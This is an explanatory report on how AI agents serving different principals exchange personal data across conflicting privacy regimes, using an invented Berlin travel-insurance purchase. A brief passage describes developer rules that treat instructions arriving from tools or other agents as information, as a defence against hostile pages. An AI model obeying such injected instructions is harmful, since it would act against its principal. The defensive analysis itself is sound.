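# How AI agents built under conflicting privacy and data rules should transact with each other

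## Who and what is involved when two agents exchange personal data

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions and sends messages on someone's behalf with limited supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only describes hotels, an agent can book a room. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, collects definitions from Google, IBM, Anthropic and several academic groups and describes an emerging consensus that the person supplies the goal and the agent works out the steps. Some of those steps now involve other people's agents, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's or one company's agent hands part of a job to another's. Personal data often passes between the agents, and the two sides may work under different laws, company policies and instructions.

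Ordinary consumers can already have agents of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced always-on personal assistants that carry out tasks by themselves (*Introducing dots*), and in December it extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Since November, eligible online businesses in the United States have also been able to publish an agent that answers customers' questions, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes.

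### An invented purchase

In a hypothetical case, a traveller who lives in Berlin uses an assistant built by a US company to find travel health insurance. The traveller has authorised a premium of up to 180 euros but given no instructions about data. The assistant finds an Indian insurer that sells through its own agent. That agent asks for the traveller's date of birth, home address, passport number, medication list and last two years of appointments, as well as the details of the traveller's partner. The insurer keeps its files for seven years and forwards them to an underwriting agent in the United States, which assesses and prices the risk.

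The traveller is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for. The insurer is the principal of the other agent, which the traveller's side calls the counterparty agent. The term "principal" comes from agency law, which deals with people who act for others, such as brokers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares agency law with computer science and finds that they only partly match. Both fields have studied how an agent should fill the gaps in vague instructions, but computer scientists have done much less work on loyalty and on the third parties an agent deals with. An exchange of personal data raises both of these issues.

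*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 recorded runs of this arrangement across 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. Each agent sat in its own isolated container with its own documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. No agent could finish the task alone, each held information the others could not see, and each answered to a separate principal. All of that is true of the Berlin purchase. The paper also sorted its scenarios by how far the principals' interests agreed. The Berlin purchase belongs somewhere in the middle of that scale, because both sides want a policy sold, but the insurer gains from knowing more about the traveller than the traveller may want to reveal.

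### Whose data it is

So far there is one person on each side, but personal data brings in others. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. (The Luxembourg data protection authority, CNPD, publishes the text.) This definition applies regardless of who wrote the information down or whose device holds it.

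An assistant's principal is therefore often not the data subject. As Berrick notes, agents may be most valuable when they can work with sensitive data such as a person's email, calendar, finances and healthcare decisions. But an inbox consists largely of what other people wrote. If the traveller's sister writes about her diagnosis, she is the data subject, even though the message is in the traveller's account and the traveller gave the assistant access. Likewise, the partner's details in the purchase are about the partner, and an appointment with a couples' counsellor is about two people.

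The GDPR defines consent as an indication of the data subject's own wishes, so the traveller's approval of a transfer may count as consent for the medication list, but it cannot count as the partner's consent. The transfer may still be lawful, because European law allows data processing on grounds other than consent. The partner also has no agent in the conversation. Shekkizhar and colleagues judge each agent by how well it serves its own principal, which makes sense for a negotiation, but such a score gives no separate weight to the interests of someone whom no agent represents.

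*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the related risk that an assistant with broad access will pick up information in one setting and use it in another where it does not belong, especially if the same assistant handles both a person's private and professional life. Privacy scholars would call this a breach of contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from.

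In law, the controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer looks like a controller, since it chose the questions, the seven years and the American underwriter. The company behind the assistant is harder to place, because the traveller set the goal, the company designed the system, and the software picked the steps. The agents themselves are neither, because both definitions cover only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) likewise treats organisations as responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. But the ICO's *Tech futures* report on agentic AI puts the division of controller and processor duties first in its list of new risks.

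National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues that the GDPR expects a human controller to set the purpose before collecting any data, whereas an agent decides its intermediate steps as it works. The article reports that defenders of the present law say a controller can declare a broad purpose at the outset, but the ICO counts overly broad purposes among the risks. The objection has less force for the Berlin purchase than for a general-purpose assistant browsing the web, because anyone can write down the purpose of selling one insurance policy in advance.

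### The steps of a transaction

An exchange like this one has seven steps, and trouble at a late step often starts at an earlier one.

1. Discovery: the assistant finds the insurer's agent and learns what it offers.
2. Request: the insurer's agent sends its list of wanted data.
3. Check of the rules: the assistant works out which rules apply to each item, and whether they agree.
4. Agreement: the two agents settle what the assistant will send, for what purpose, for how long, and who else may receive it.
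5. Transfer: the data leaves the assistant. From here on the traveller depends on the insurer's conduct.
6. Later use: the insurer prices the policy, and the American underwriting agent gets the file.
7. Deletion: the insurer, and everyone who received a copy from it, erases the data. On the insurer's present practice that is seven years away.

Current tools support some of these steps much better than others. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave their agents four tools, to list the other agents, send a message, wait for replies and file the finished work. These are enough for discovery, request and transfer. The agents had to check rules and agree on terms internally or in their messages, and what two agents settle in messages can get lost. The researchers saw agents share facts in conversation that never reached the matching field in either party's records. Similarly, the insurer's agent could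 promise to delete the appointments after the trip while the insurer's database still keeps them for seven years. Each run ended when the work was filed, so the experiment mostly did not cover later use and deletion.

Even agents that could see the full directory often contacted no one unless the task named the documents another agent held.

### The rules each agent carries

A rule here means anything that limits an exchange. An agent is subject to several layers of rules at once, each written by different people.

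| Layer | Who sets it | In the Berlin purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, courts and regulators | The GDPR, and possibly Indian and US law |
| Contract | The parties to it | The traveller's terms with the assistant's maker; the insurer's agreement with the underwriter |
| Company policy | Each company, for itself | The insurer's list of questions and its seven-year files |
| Developer's instructions | The company that trains the model, and any business that builds a product on it | When the assistant may send health data and when it must stop and ask |
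| User's instructions | The person using the agent | A premium of up to 180 euros |

The seven-year period appears here as company policy, but it might instead reflect a legal duty, and the insurer's agent need not reveal which. This matters because an insurer can waive its own policy for one customer, but not a statute.

The developer's layer is probably the least familiar. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example that ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, but if both are root rules, it should default to doing nothing. OpenAI has since revised the document, and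 the August 2026 changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and how a model describes its own abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the text, and it treats usage policies, monitoring and product features such as memory as further layers outside the *Model Spec*.

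The user's layer tends to include little about personal data. The *Model Spec* requires an agreed scope before an agent acts alone, and it lists data among the things a scope should cover. But its sample record has a named field for the maximum cost and none for data, which would have to go under tool constraints or free text. Payment products have a similar gap. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced for some US customers, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card before the agent pays, but not the personal data that the merchant has collected along the way. Users can set more detailed limits themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how they can use custom rules and define what the agent may do on its own. The Berlin traveller thought only about the price, as many real travellers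 presumably do.

The 180-euro budget only authorizes the assistant to spend up to that amount. It does not determine whether a passport number may go to India.

### How two well-behaved agents come to disagree

A sale can stall even when neither agent is malicious or broken, and each is loyal to its principal and follows its own rules exactly. For example, the insurer's agent might ask for two years of appointments because its principal's policy requires them, while the assistant withholds them because its instructions are to send no more than the task needs.

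Ranking instructions by authority does not resolve the conflict, because each agent's ranking covers only its own side. Under the *Model Spec*, a model must treat instructions that arrive through a tool as information, with no authority unless someone higher up grants it. A message from the insurer's agent would normally arrive this way. The rule is a sensible defence against hostile web pages, but it also means that the assistant must treat the insurer's retention rule as an outsider's claim, even with an Indian statute behind it. If the insurer's agent runs on a similar scheme, the traveller's wishes have no authority over it either. OpenAI does instruct its models to stay within applicable law, and gives the locations of the developer and the user as examples of what that may depend on. The examples do not include the location of the counterparty or of a data subject who is not the user.

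Each agent is also poorly placed to find out whether the other is right. It cannot read the other's contracts or policies, only what the other chooses to report about them, and today's agents do not seem inclined to check. In more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent re-fetching a document or re-querying a source to test another agent's factual claim. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, so the result is not due to old or weak systems. The scenarios were diagnostic, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong in everyday use, but the absence of any such check across that many runs is hard to dismiss. On this evidence, an assistant that is told "our law requires seven years" will probably take it as true.

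Two human employees in the same position could set the file aside and call a lawyer, but an agent in the middle of a purchase has to do something next, even if that is only to stop. It might refuse, follow its own side's rules, apply the strictest rule on every point, or ask the traveller. The agent's builder has to choose among these before the conflict arises, usually without knowing which countries or companies it will involve. What should an agent do by default when the rules conflict and nobody has told it which one takes precedence?

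## Finding which rules apply to an exchange

Before the assistant can deal with conflicting rules, it has to work out which rules apply to the purchase. A data protection law applies when certain facts, called its triggers, are present. The usual triggers are where the data subject lives or is located, where a company is established, where it processes the data, and whom it is trying to sell to. Each law combines these differently, so one file can fall under several laws or none.

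### Establishment and targeting in the EU

Article 3 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets two main triggers for the law to apply. The establishment trigger covers processing in the context of the activities of a controller's or processor's establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The targeting trigger covers companies with no EU establishment when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what people do there.

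The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) explain how the EU's national regulators interpret both triggers. An establishment requires stable arrangements and real activity, though for an online business a single employee can be enough. The establishment doesn't have to process the data itself. For example, if a Chinese online shop processes all its data in China but has a marketing office in Berlin, the GDPR covers the processing for its European sales, because the office helps make them profitable. The customers' location doesn't matter under this trigger, so a French company must follow the GDPR even if its car-sharing app works only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

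Targeting depends on intention. Signs of that intention include advertising in a member state, delivering there, accepting euros and using a language foreign to the seller's country. A Turkish website that offers photo albums in German, French and Dutch, takes euros and ships to Germany is targeting people in the EU. An Australian news service that requires an Australian phone number is not targeting them, even when a subscriber opens it on holiday in Germany.

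The Board had websites in mind, and some of these signs are less reliable when a company uses an AI agent. An insurer's agent built on a language model can answer in German and quote a price in euros to anyone who asks, even if the insurer never decided to sell in Germany. The insurer could argue that it serves Europeans only incidentally, which the Board accepts as a reason why the GDPR would not apply. That argument gets weaker with every policy it sells after seeing a Berlin address. A better sign is whether the insurer has appointed a representative in the EU, as companies caught by the targeting trigger generally must. If its privacy notice names one, the insurer evidently thinks the GDPR applies, but the assistant can conclude very little from a notice that doesn't.

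The Board also says that Article 3 applies to a processing activity, not to a company as a whole. The insurer may be subject to the GDPR for the Berlin policy but not for one sold in Mumbai. An assistant therefore cannot check once whether the GDPR applies to a company and reuse the answer for every exchange.

### India, China and California

India's counterpart, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (the DPDP Act), covers digital personal data that anyone processes within India, whoever the data is about. Under Section 3, it also covers processing abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. The Act doesn't apply merely because a company is established in India, so the location of the processing matters much more than it does in Europe. If an Indian insurer ran its European business entirely from servers and offices in Singapore, the Act probably wouldn't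 cover that business.

Section 17 then removes most of the company's duties toward many foreign customers. It applies when someone based in India processes the data of people outside India under a contract with a person outside India. The company must still keep the data secure and remains responsible for its processors, but the rules on consent, individual rights and transfers abroad no longer apply. This exemption suits India's outsourcing industry, and its wording would also cover a policy sold to a traveller in Berlin. But there is no contract yet when the insurer's agent sends its questions, so the exemption may not cover the data the traveller provides to get a quote. It might also stop applying if the trip is to India and the traveller makes a claim from there.

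None of these Indian provisions is in force yet. The government's commencement notification, reproduced in MYND Integrated Solutions' *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), sets out three stages. The definitions and the sections setting up a Data Protection Board took effect on 13 November 2025. The registration of consent managers, which are services that let people give and withdraw consent in one place, followed a year later. Nearly everything else, including the triggers, the exemption and the transfer rule, starts on 13 May 2027. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that India's technology minister had stated an intention to shorten the transition, but the May date still stood when Rijo (2026) covered the second stage in mid-November in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. The Board had no members at that point. A ministry official told Hindustan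 Times that the government had not finalised the appointments by 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

Until May 2027, companies remain subject to an older Indian regime, made up of section 43A of the Information Technology Act and 2011 rules that classify health information as sensitive. An assistant with the stored fact "India: DPDP Act" would therefore rely on the wrong law in December 2026, although the same entry would be correct in June 2027.

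China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) covers processing inside China, though the English text is ambiguous. In China Daily's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), Article 3 applies to "the processing of personal information of natural persons within the territory", where "within the territory" could describe either the people or the processing. In the Chinese original, the phrase describes the processing. The law also applies to companies abroad that handle data about people in China to sell them something or analyse their behaviour, much as the GDPR does.

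California relies on residence. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which voters expanded in 2020 through the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), protects consumers, and it defines a consumer as a resident of the state. It binds for-profit companies that do business in California and meet at least one of three tests:

- annual revenue above about 26.6 million dollars;
- buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households;
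- earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

The CCPA takes its definition of residence from tax rules. A Californian who spends three months in Berlin normally remains a consumer under the CCPA, and a German tourist in Los Angeles does not become one. If the American underwriter had its office in San Francisco, the file on the traveller from Berlin could therefore be held in California without CCPA protection.

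### Why citizenship rarely matters

None of the four laws applies on the basis of citizenship. The Board's guidelines are explicit about this for the GDPR. A bank in Taiwan that serves only the Taiwanese market does not become subject to the GDPR because some of its customers are German citizens. An Indian citizen who lives in Berlin has the same protection as a German neighbour. *Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* (Kabgere, 2026), a simulation of agents that are unsure which law applies, records each person's citizenship only as a control that no rule uses.

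Nationality does matter under some other laws. The US Privacy Act of 1974, for example, which governs files held by federal agencies, protects citizens and permanent residents. But for a commercial exchange like the Berlin purchase, a designer who sorts people by nationality will often apply the wrong law. The insurer's agent has asked for a passport number, which would help establish nationality, but no trigger depends on that. The home address is more useful but not conclusive, because the targeting trigger depends on where the person is when the offer is made, and someone who lives in Berlin may be buying insurance while staying at a hotel in Singapore.

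### Rules on sending data abroad

A law that applies to the data may also restrict sending it to another country. Chapter V of the GDPR allows a transfer outside the EU on one of three bases.

The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country, or part of its economy, protects data well enough. Transfers then need no special authorisation. India has no such decision and is unlikely to get one soon, because Article 45 requires the Commission to consider whether the country has an independent and effectively functioning supervisory authority, and India's board has no members. For the United States, the Commission's 2023 decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so the assistant would have to check whether the underwriter has joined.

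Without an adequacy decision, a company can provide safeguards, such as standard contract clauses adopted by the Commission or binding rules within a corporate group. Data subjects must also have enforceable rights and legal remedies. Companies normally arrange these safeguards in advance, so an assistant that first contacted the insurer's agent a minute ago has none in place.

That leaves the exceptions in Article 49. Data may go abroad if the data subject explicitly consents after learning of the risks, or if the transfer is necessary for a contract with the data subject or for steps they requested before signing one. Another exception covers contracts between the controller and someone else that are made in the data subject's interest. The traveller's date of birth easily fits the contract exception, and the medication list probably does, since an insurer can hardly price medical cover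 without some health information. Two years of appointments are much harder to justify as necessary. The partner's details could be sent if the policy also covers the partner, but if the traveller is going alone, none of the contract exceptions seems to apply to them. The GDPR's recitals also describe the contract exceptions as meant for occasional transfers, so an insurer that sells this way every day may have trouble relying on them even where they fit.

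Chapter V also covers onward transfers, so sending the file from India to the American underwriter needs a basis as well.

It is less clear who is making the transfer from Berlin. In separate guidelines finalised in 2023, the European Data Protection Board takes the view that people who give their own data directly to a foreign company make no transfer in the sense of Chapter V. Its example is a woman in Italy who fills in an online order form for a shop in Singapore. The guidelines do not discuss AI agents. If the assistant is just a more elaborate way for the traveller to fill in a form, Chapter V does not apply to this step, but it does apply if the company behind the assistant is acting as a controller or processor when its servers send the data. Both readings seem defensible, so whether the message is a regulated export could depend on which one a court prefers.

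India takes the opposite approach to Europe. Section 16 of the DPDP Act will allow transfers to every country except those the government names, and it had named none by June 2026, according to a lawyer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *DPDP Act Allows Free Overseas Transfer of Data* (2026). Stricter laws for particular industries will continue to apply. MYND Integrated Solutions' *Rule 15* adds that the government may set requirements for making data available to a foreign state or to anyone a foreign state controls. This condition will also start in May 2027. The 2011 rules, which still apply, are closer to the European model in one way. They let a company send sensitive data abroad only to recipients that ensure the same level of protection, and only if a contract makes it necessary or the person has consented.

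China generally requires a government security assessment, a certification or a standard contract before personal data leaves the country, plus separate consent where consent is the legal basis. Since 2024 it has exempted some transfers needed for a contract, including flight and hotel bookings. Free-trade zones can go further with negative lists, which name the data that still needs one of these procedures and exempt the rest. Shanghai enlarged its scheme in May 2026, and China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) describes the change as easing compliance for foreign-invested companies. Two months later, China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reported that the travel company Ctrip had been fined 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data, and took the fine as a sign of tougher enforcement. So an agent that books travel in China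 can rely on more exemptions than before, but faces a greater risk if it misjudges one.

The CCPA has no general limit on sending data abroad. It regulates the sale and sharing of data, and the contracts that cover them, in the same way whether the recipient is in Nevada or India.

The European rules may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal left Article 3 and Chapter V unchanged but would have redefined personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. Under that definition, a coded medical file could be personal data for the insurer, which holds the key, but not for the underwriter, which doesn't. This would be a significant change for agents, because the sender would have to know what else the recipient has.

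### What developers tell their models

An assistant that has found the applicable laws still acts on its developer's instructions, and two leading developers publish theirs. OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, a document mostly about values and judgement. This comparison uses the version of the constitution published in January 2026.

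Like the *Model Spec*, the constitution treats a message from an agent that is not the model's principal as information, not as an order. It also says that if an agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check it if the consequences are serious. If the insurer's agent wrote that the partner had already consented, Claude should not count that as the partner's consent.

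They differ more on third parties. Anthropic asks Claude to treat people who are not its principals with decency and care, and not to harm or deceive them on a principal's behalf. The *Model Spec* mentions third parties mostly in specific prohibitions, such as those against helping someone monitor another person without authorisation.

The *Model Spec* covers personal data in more detail than the constitution does. Its privacy section states that the model should refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, judge what is private partly from the context, and be wary of compiling profiles of private individuals. When the model uses tools on personal information, it should make clear why. The constitution lists privacy among the values Claude has to weigh and states that Claude should handle entrusted information responsibly. Claude should also refuse to help a business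 that deploys it with unauthorised data collection from the business's users.

Most of this guidance deals with a user who pries into someone else's life or a business that exploits its users. But in the Berlin purchase, the traveller wants the policy, the insurer has ordinary reasons to ask, and the open question is whether the partner's details may go to India. Both developers want their models to respect the law, but neither document explains how to find out which country's law applies. The constitution gives Claude more reason to think about the partner, and the *Model Spec* gives its models more definite rules, but an agent following either document still needs to know the facts that trigger each law.

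### The Irish regulator's statement

The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, raises a concern about people like the partner and the traveller's sister, whose message about her diagnosis sits in the traveller's inbox. The DPC, the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies, warned that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access on an unprecedented scale to some of the most private data about a person. The people who write to that person are likely to have no idea that an agent may read what they send.

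Several companies had planned to train their AI models on data that agents and similar tools extract from private messages. The DPC told them this would breach the GDPR and secured commitments that the training will not happen. Several also made commitments about special category data, the GDPR's term for health information and other sensitive data, but talks on that subject continue. The DPC did not name the companies or publish the text of the commitments. It promised to make sure the companies keep them, taking further regulatory action where necessary.

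The commitments protect the sister from only one use of her message. They don't settle whether the assistant may read it to answer a question from the traveller, or mention her diagnosis to an insurer that asks about family history. The DPC limited its statement to model training and said it would keep assessing other issues with agents. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, but someone who has never used the assistant is unlikely to know there is anything to opt out of.

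The insurer might answer to a different regulator. A company with an EU establishment can deal mainly with one lead authority, which is why the DPC supervises so many of them. The European Data Protection Board confirms that a company that only targets the EU from outside cannot use this arrangement. It may have to deal with the authorities of several countries. If something went wrong with the Berlin purchase, the DPC might take the lead on the assistant's maker while Berlin's authority investigated the insurer.

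### The Berlin purchase, party by party

The table applies these rules to the traveller's purchase as of December 2026.

| Party | Rules that probably apply | Why | What the assistant may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller | No duties under the GDPR | The law exempts purely personal activity | Whether the trip is partly for work |
| The assistant's US maker | GDPR | It offers a service to people in the EU, or has an establishment there | Whether its maker is a controller, a processor or neither for this message |
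| The same company | CCPA, for Californian users only | The CCPA protects residents of California | Whether the traveller is a Californian staying in Berlin for a few months |
| The Indian insurer | GDPR, if it targets people in the EU | It has no EU establishment, so only targeting can trigger the law | Whether the insurer means to sell in Germany or simply answers whoever asks |
| The same insurer | India's 2011 rules now; from 13 May 2027 the DPDP Act, perhaps without most of its duties | It processes the data in India | Where its servers and staff are; whether the traveller will be in India |
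| The American underwriter | GDPR, if it works on the insurer's instructions and the insurer is covered | A processor's work for a company that targets the EU comes under the GDPR too | Whether the underwriter follows instructions or decides for itself how to use the file |
| The partner | No duties; GDPR protection as a data subject wherever the GDPR covers the company | The medical and personal details are about the partner | Whether the partner is travelling, and knows about the request |

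The PIPL does not apply in this example, because nobody in it is in China and nothing happens there. That would change if the insurer had a Chinese subcontractor process its files.

Some of the missing facts are easy to get. The traveller can say where the trip goes and whether the partner is coming, and the Commission publishes the list of countries with adequacy decisions. Only the insurer knows others, such as where its servers are and what its contract with the underwriter says. The assistant can ask the insurer's agent, but it has little way of checking the reply. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed never tried to check a reply.

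The insurer's agent, in turn, cannot tell whether European law covers the sale without knowing which country the customer is in. The assistant can name the country without sending the home address.

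## Telling stricter rules from contradictory ones

Once the assistant has a list of rules that probably apply, it can check whether any action satisfies all of them, and usually one does. If one rule lets a company keep a file for up to one year and another for up to seven, the company can delete the file after a year and break neither. A contradiction, where every available action breaks some rule, is rarer and more serious. The assistant will abandon purchases it could have completed if it treats every difference between rules as a contradiction, but if it never recognizes one, it might delete records that a court has ordered its company to keep.

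### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

Since the 1950s, logicians have described such rules in deontic logic, which *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) uses to check data against regulations automatically. An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows it without requiring it. A duty to keep a file amounts to a prohibition on deleting it, and a permission to delete the file means that no such prohibition applies.

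*Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019), a paper on finding conflicts in contracts, says two rules conflict when nobody can comply with both at once. The table applies this test to one action, sending the traveller's medication list to the insurer.

| One rule | Another rule | Can the assistant comply with both? |
|---|---|---|
| Must not send it | Must not send it | Yes, by withholding it |
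| May send it | Must not send it | Yes, by withholding it |
| May send it | May send it | Yes, either way |
| Must send it | May send it | Yes, by sending it |
| Must send it | Must send it | Yes, by sending it |
| Must send it | Must not send it | No |

Two prohibitions on different actions are compatible too, as long as the agent can avoid both actions. A company that holds a file, for example, has no option besides keeping it or deleting it, so it cannot obey both a ban on keeping the file and a ban on deleting it. A duty to delete the file and a duty to keep it conflict for the same reason.

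Some legal theorists use the word "conflict" more broadly. Erich Vranes also includes clashes between a permission and a prohibition, though according to *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* he calls these "unilateral". Using the permission violates the prohibition, but obeying the prohibition doesn't violate the permission. The broader usage makes sense because some permissions exist for somebody's benefit and are worthless if prohibitions always override them. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) describes a classification by Hamner Hill that includes cases where one rule merely thwarts the function of another. For an agent checking whether it can comply with every rule, though, only the last row of the table is a contradiction.

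### The intersection test

The simplest formal test is to write each rule as a limit on some quantity and see which values satisfy all of them. For retention, the quantity is the number of months *t* that a company keeps a record. The figures here are invented.

Suppose one rule lets a company keep a record for at most 12 months and another for at most 7 years. The first rule is stricter, but the company can comply with both by deleting the record within 12 months. If the second rule instead required the company to keep the record for at least 5 years, the rules would contradict each other, because no retention period is both at most 12 months and at least 5 years.

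Any number of such rules are compatible if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. The agent therefore has to know whether each figure is a minimum or a maximum, and "seven years" on its own could be either. In the Berlin purchase it might be neither, since "we keep files for seven years" may only describe the insurer's practice.

When rules list what they permit, such as storage locations, comparing them in pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose one rule allows storage in India or Singapore, another in Singapore or the United States, and a third in India or the United States. Each pair of rules shares a country, but no country appears in all three, so a company that must store a file that all three rules cover cannot comply.

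Many obligations bind only whoever holds the data, so a rule that medical records be kept for at least five years doesn't require a company to collect them. The assistant can therefore avoid a contradiction between retention rules by withholding the record, but once the insurer has received it, the insurer can't avoid the contradiction.

Two rules may also overlap only in part. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) builds on the philosopher Alf Ross to distinguish three cases:

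- In a direct conflict, the rules cover the same behaviour, as when one requires a company to keep the medication list and another forbids it.
- In an indirect conflict, one behaviour includes the other. A duty to keep the whole insurance file conflicts with a ban on keeping the medication list inside it.
- In an intersecting conflict, each rule also covers things the other doesn't. A duty to keep invoices and a ban on keeping health data collide only over an invoice that names a treatment.

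If the first rule allows an edited invoice, the company may be able to resolve the case by removing the treatment from the invoice and keeping the rest. Testing each piece of data separately is therefore better than testing the whole file.

Software can run this kind of check on a large set of rules. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) started with 1,411 possible privacy rules for a classroom, 315 of which passed a 50 per cent approval threshold in a survey. The researchers then used Z3, a logic solver, to check whether the approved rules would allow any of the 1,096 information flows that had failed the threshold. They found 138 such flows, all of which depended on someone holding two roles, such as a teaching assistant who is also a student. The American underwriter could cause the same problem if it priced policies on the insurer's instructions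 but also used the files for its own research.

### Laws against answering foreign courts

Some of the clearest contradictions arise when a court in one country orders a company to hand over data that a law in another country forbids it to disclose. Lawyers call such a law a blocking statute.

The European example is Article 48 of the GDPR, which makes a foreign court's or authority's order to disclose personal data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), such an order isn't itself a legal basis for disclosure. A company in the EU that receives one needs both a basis under Article 6, the GDPR's general list of lawful grounds, and a ground for transfer under Chapter V.

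Article 48 is therefore not an absolute ban, but without a treaty a company has few lawful ways to comply. The Board rules out contract as a legal basis, considers consent usually inappropriate where an authority is using its official powers, and accepts the company's legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances. It cites its earlier opinion on law enforcement requests, which found that people's rights would override a company's interest in avoiding foreign sanctions. Such a company can be penalized abroad for refusing a request and in Europe for complying. If a treaty provides only for cooperation between authorities, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to its national counterpart.

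Article 41 of China's PIPL prohibits anyone from giving personal information stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the approval of the Chinese authorities. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law extends the restriction to any data stored there, as Chen (2025) notes in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

Some American judges have not accepted that there is a conflict. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a magistrate judge relied on Article 13 of the PIPL, which allows processing without consent when "statutory duties or obligations" make it necessary. The judge read those words to include duties under American law, and another court followed in 2023. *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, argues convincingly that this is a mistake, because Article 13 only removes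 the need for consent, while Article 41 separately requires government approval. The post recommends the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which an American court can send its request to China's Ministry of Justice. If the ministry approves, the company can comply with both countries' laws. In such a case, the conflict may be only over how the court requests the data, not whether the company can disclose it.

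### How American courts weigh such conflicts

The leading American case began with a plane crash in Iowa in 1980. The injured people sued two French state-owned manufacturers, including Aérospatiale, and asked for documents held in France. The companies replied that a French criminal law forbade them to comply except through the Hague Evidence Convention. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Convention was optional and that the French law did not take away an American court's power to order the documents. The Court also declined, by five votes to four, to require litigants to try the Convention first.

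Instead, judges should weigh each case in a spirit of comity, meaning respect for the laws and interests of other countries. The Court listed five relevant factors, taken from a draft by the American Law Institute:

- the importance of the information to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether the requester can get it another way;
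- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or compliance would harm those of the country where the information is.

The Court did not say how much weight each factor carries. A blocking statute matters only to the extent that its terms and enforcement show what the foreign country really wants to protect. This reduced the weight of the French law, which a lower court thought France had not strictly enforced. Justice Blackmun, writing for the four, would have asked first whether there was "a true conflict", and warned that judges tend to favour their own country's procedures. According to TLB's post, American courts often order disclosure even when it violates foreign law.

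Judges use the factors to choose between two laws, but the factors don't make it lawful to break either one. An agent can help by collecting the facts the factors depend on, such as where the data came from and whether a narrower request would do. It is poorly placed to weigh the factors itself, because its principal, developer and instructions may all come from the same side of the conflict. This is a stronger form of the home bias that concerned Blackmun.

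### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 OpenAI had to keep data that it had promised users it would delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. At a hearing in January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to save everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She asked what the legal issue was "about why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI mentioned its users' wishes and many privacy laws around the world.

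Wang did not consider this an answer. Her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws required deletion. Three days later, in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025), she refused to reconsider and accepted OpenAI's statement that it was complying as the answer to her question. OpenAI's compliance proved that it was able to keep the data, but not that every privacy law allowed it to.

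OpenAI didn't press that point very hard. In its objection of 3 June, the company (OpenAI, 2025) argued that the order was useless, disproportionate and based on false assumptions, and it relied heavily on its promises to users. The brief's table of authorities lists no privacy statute. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but answered only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand. Whether the order did violate the GDPR is debatable, because the regulation's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. The order plainly contradicted OpenAI's promise to delete within 30 days, except that its terms also allowed longer retention where the law required it.

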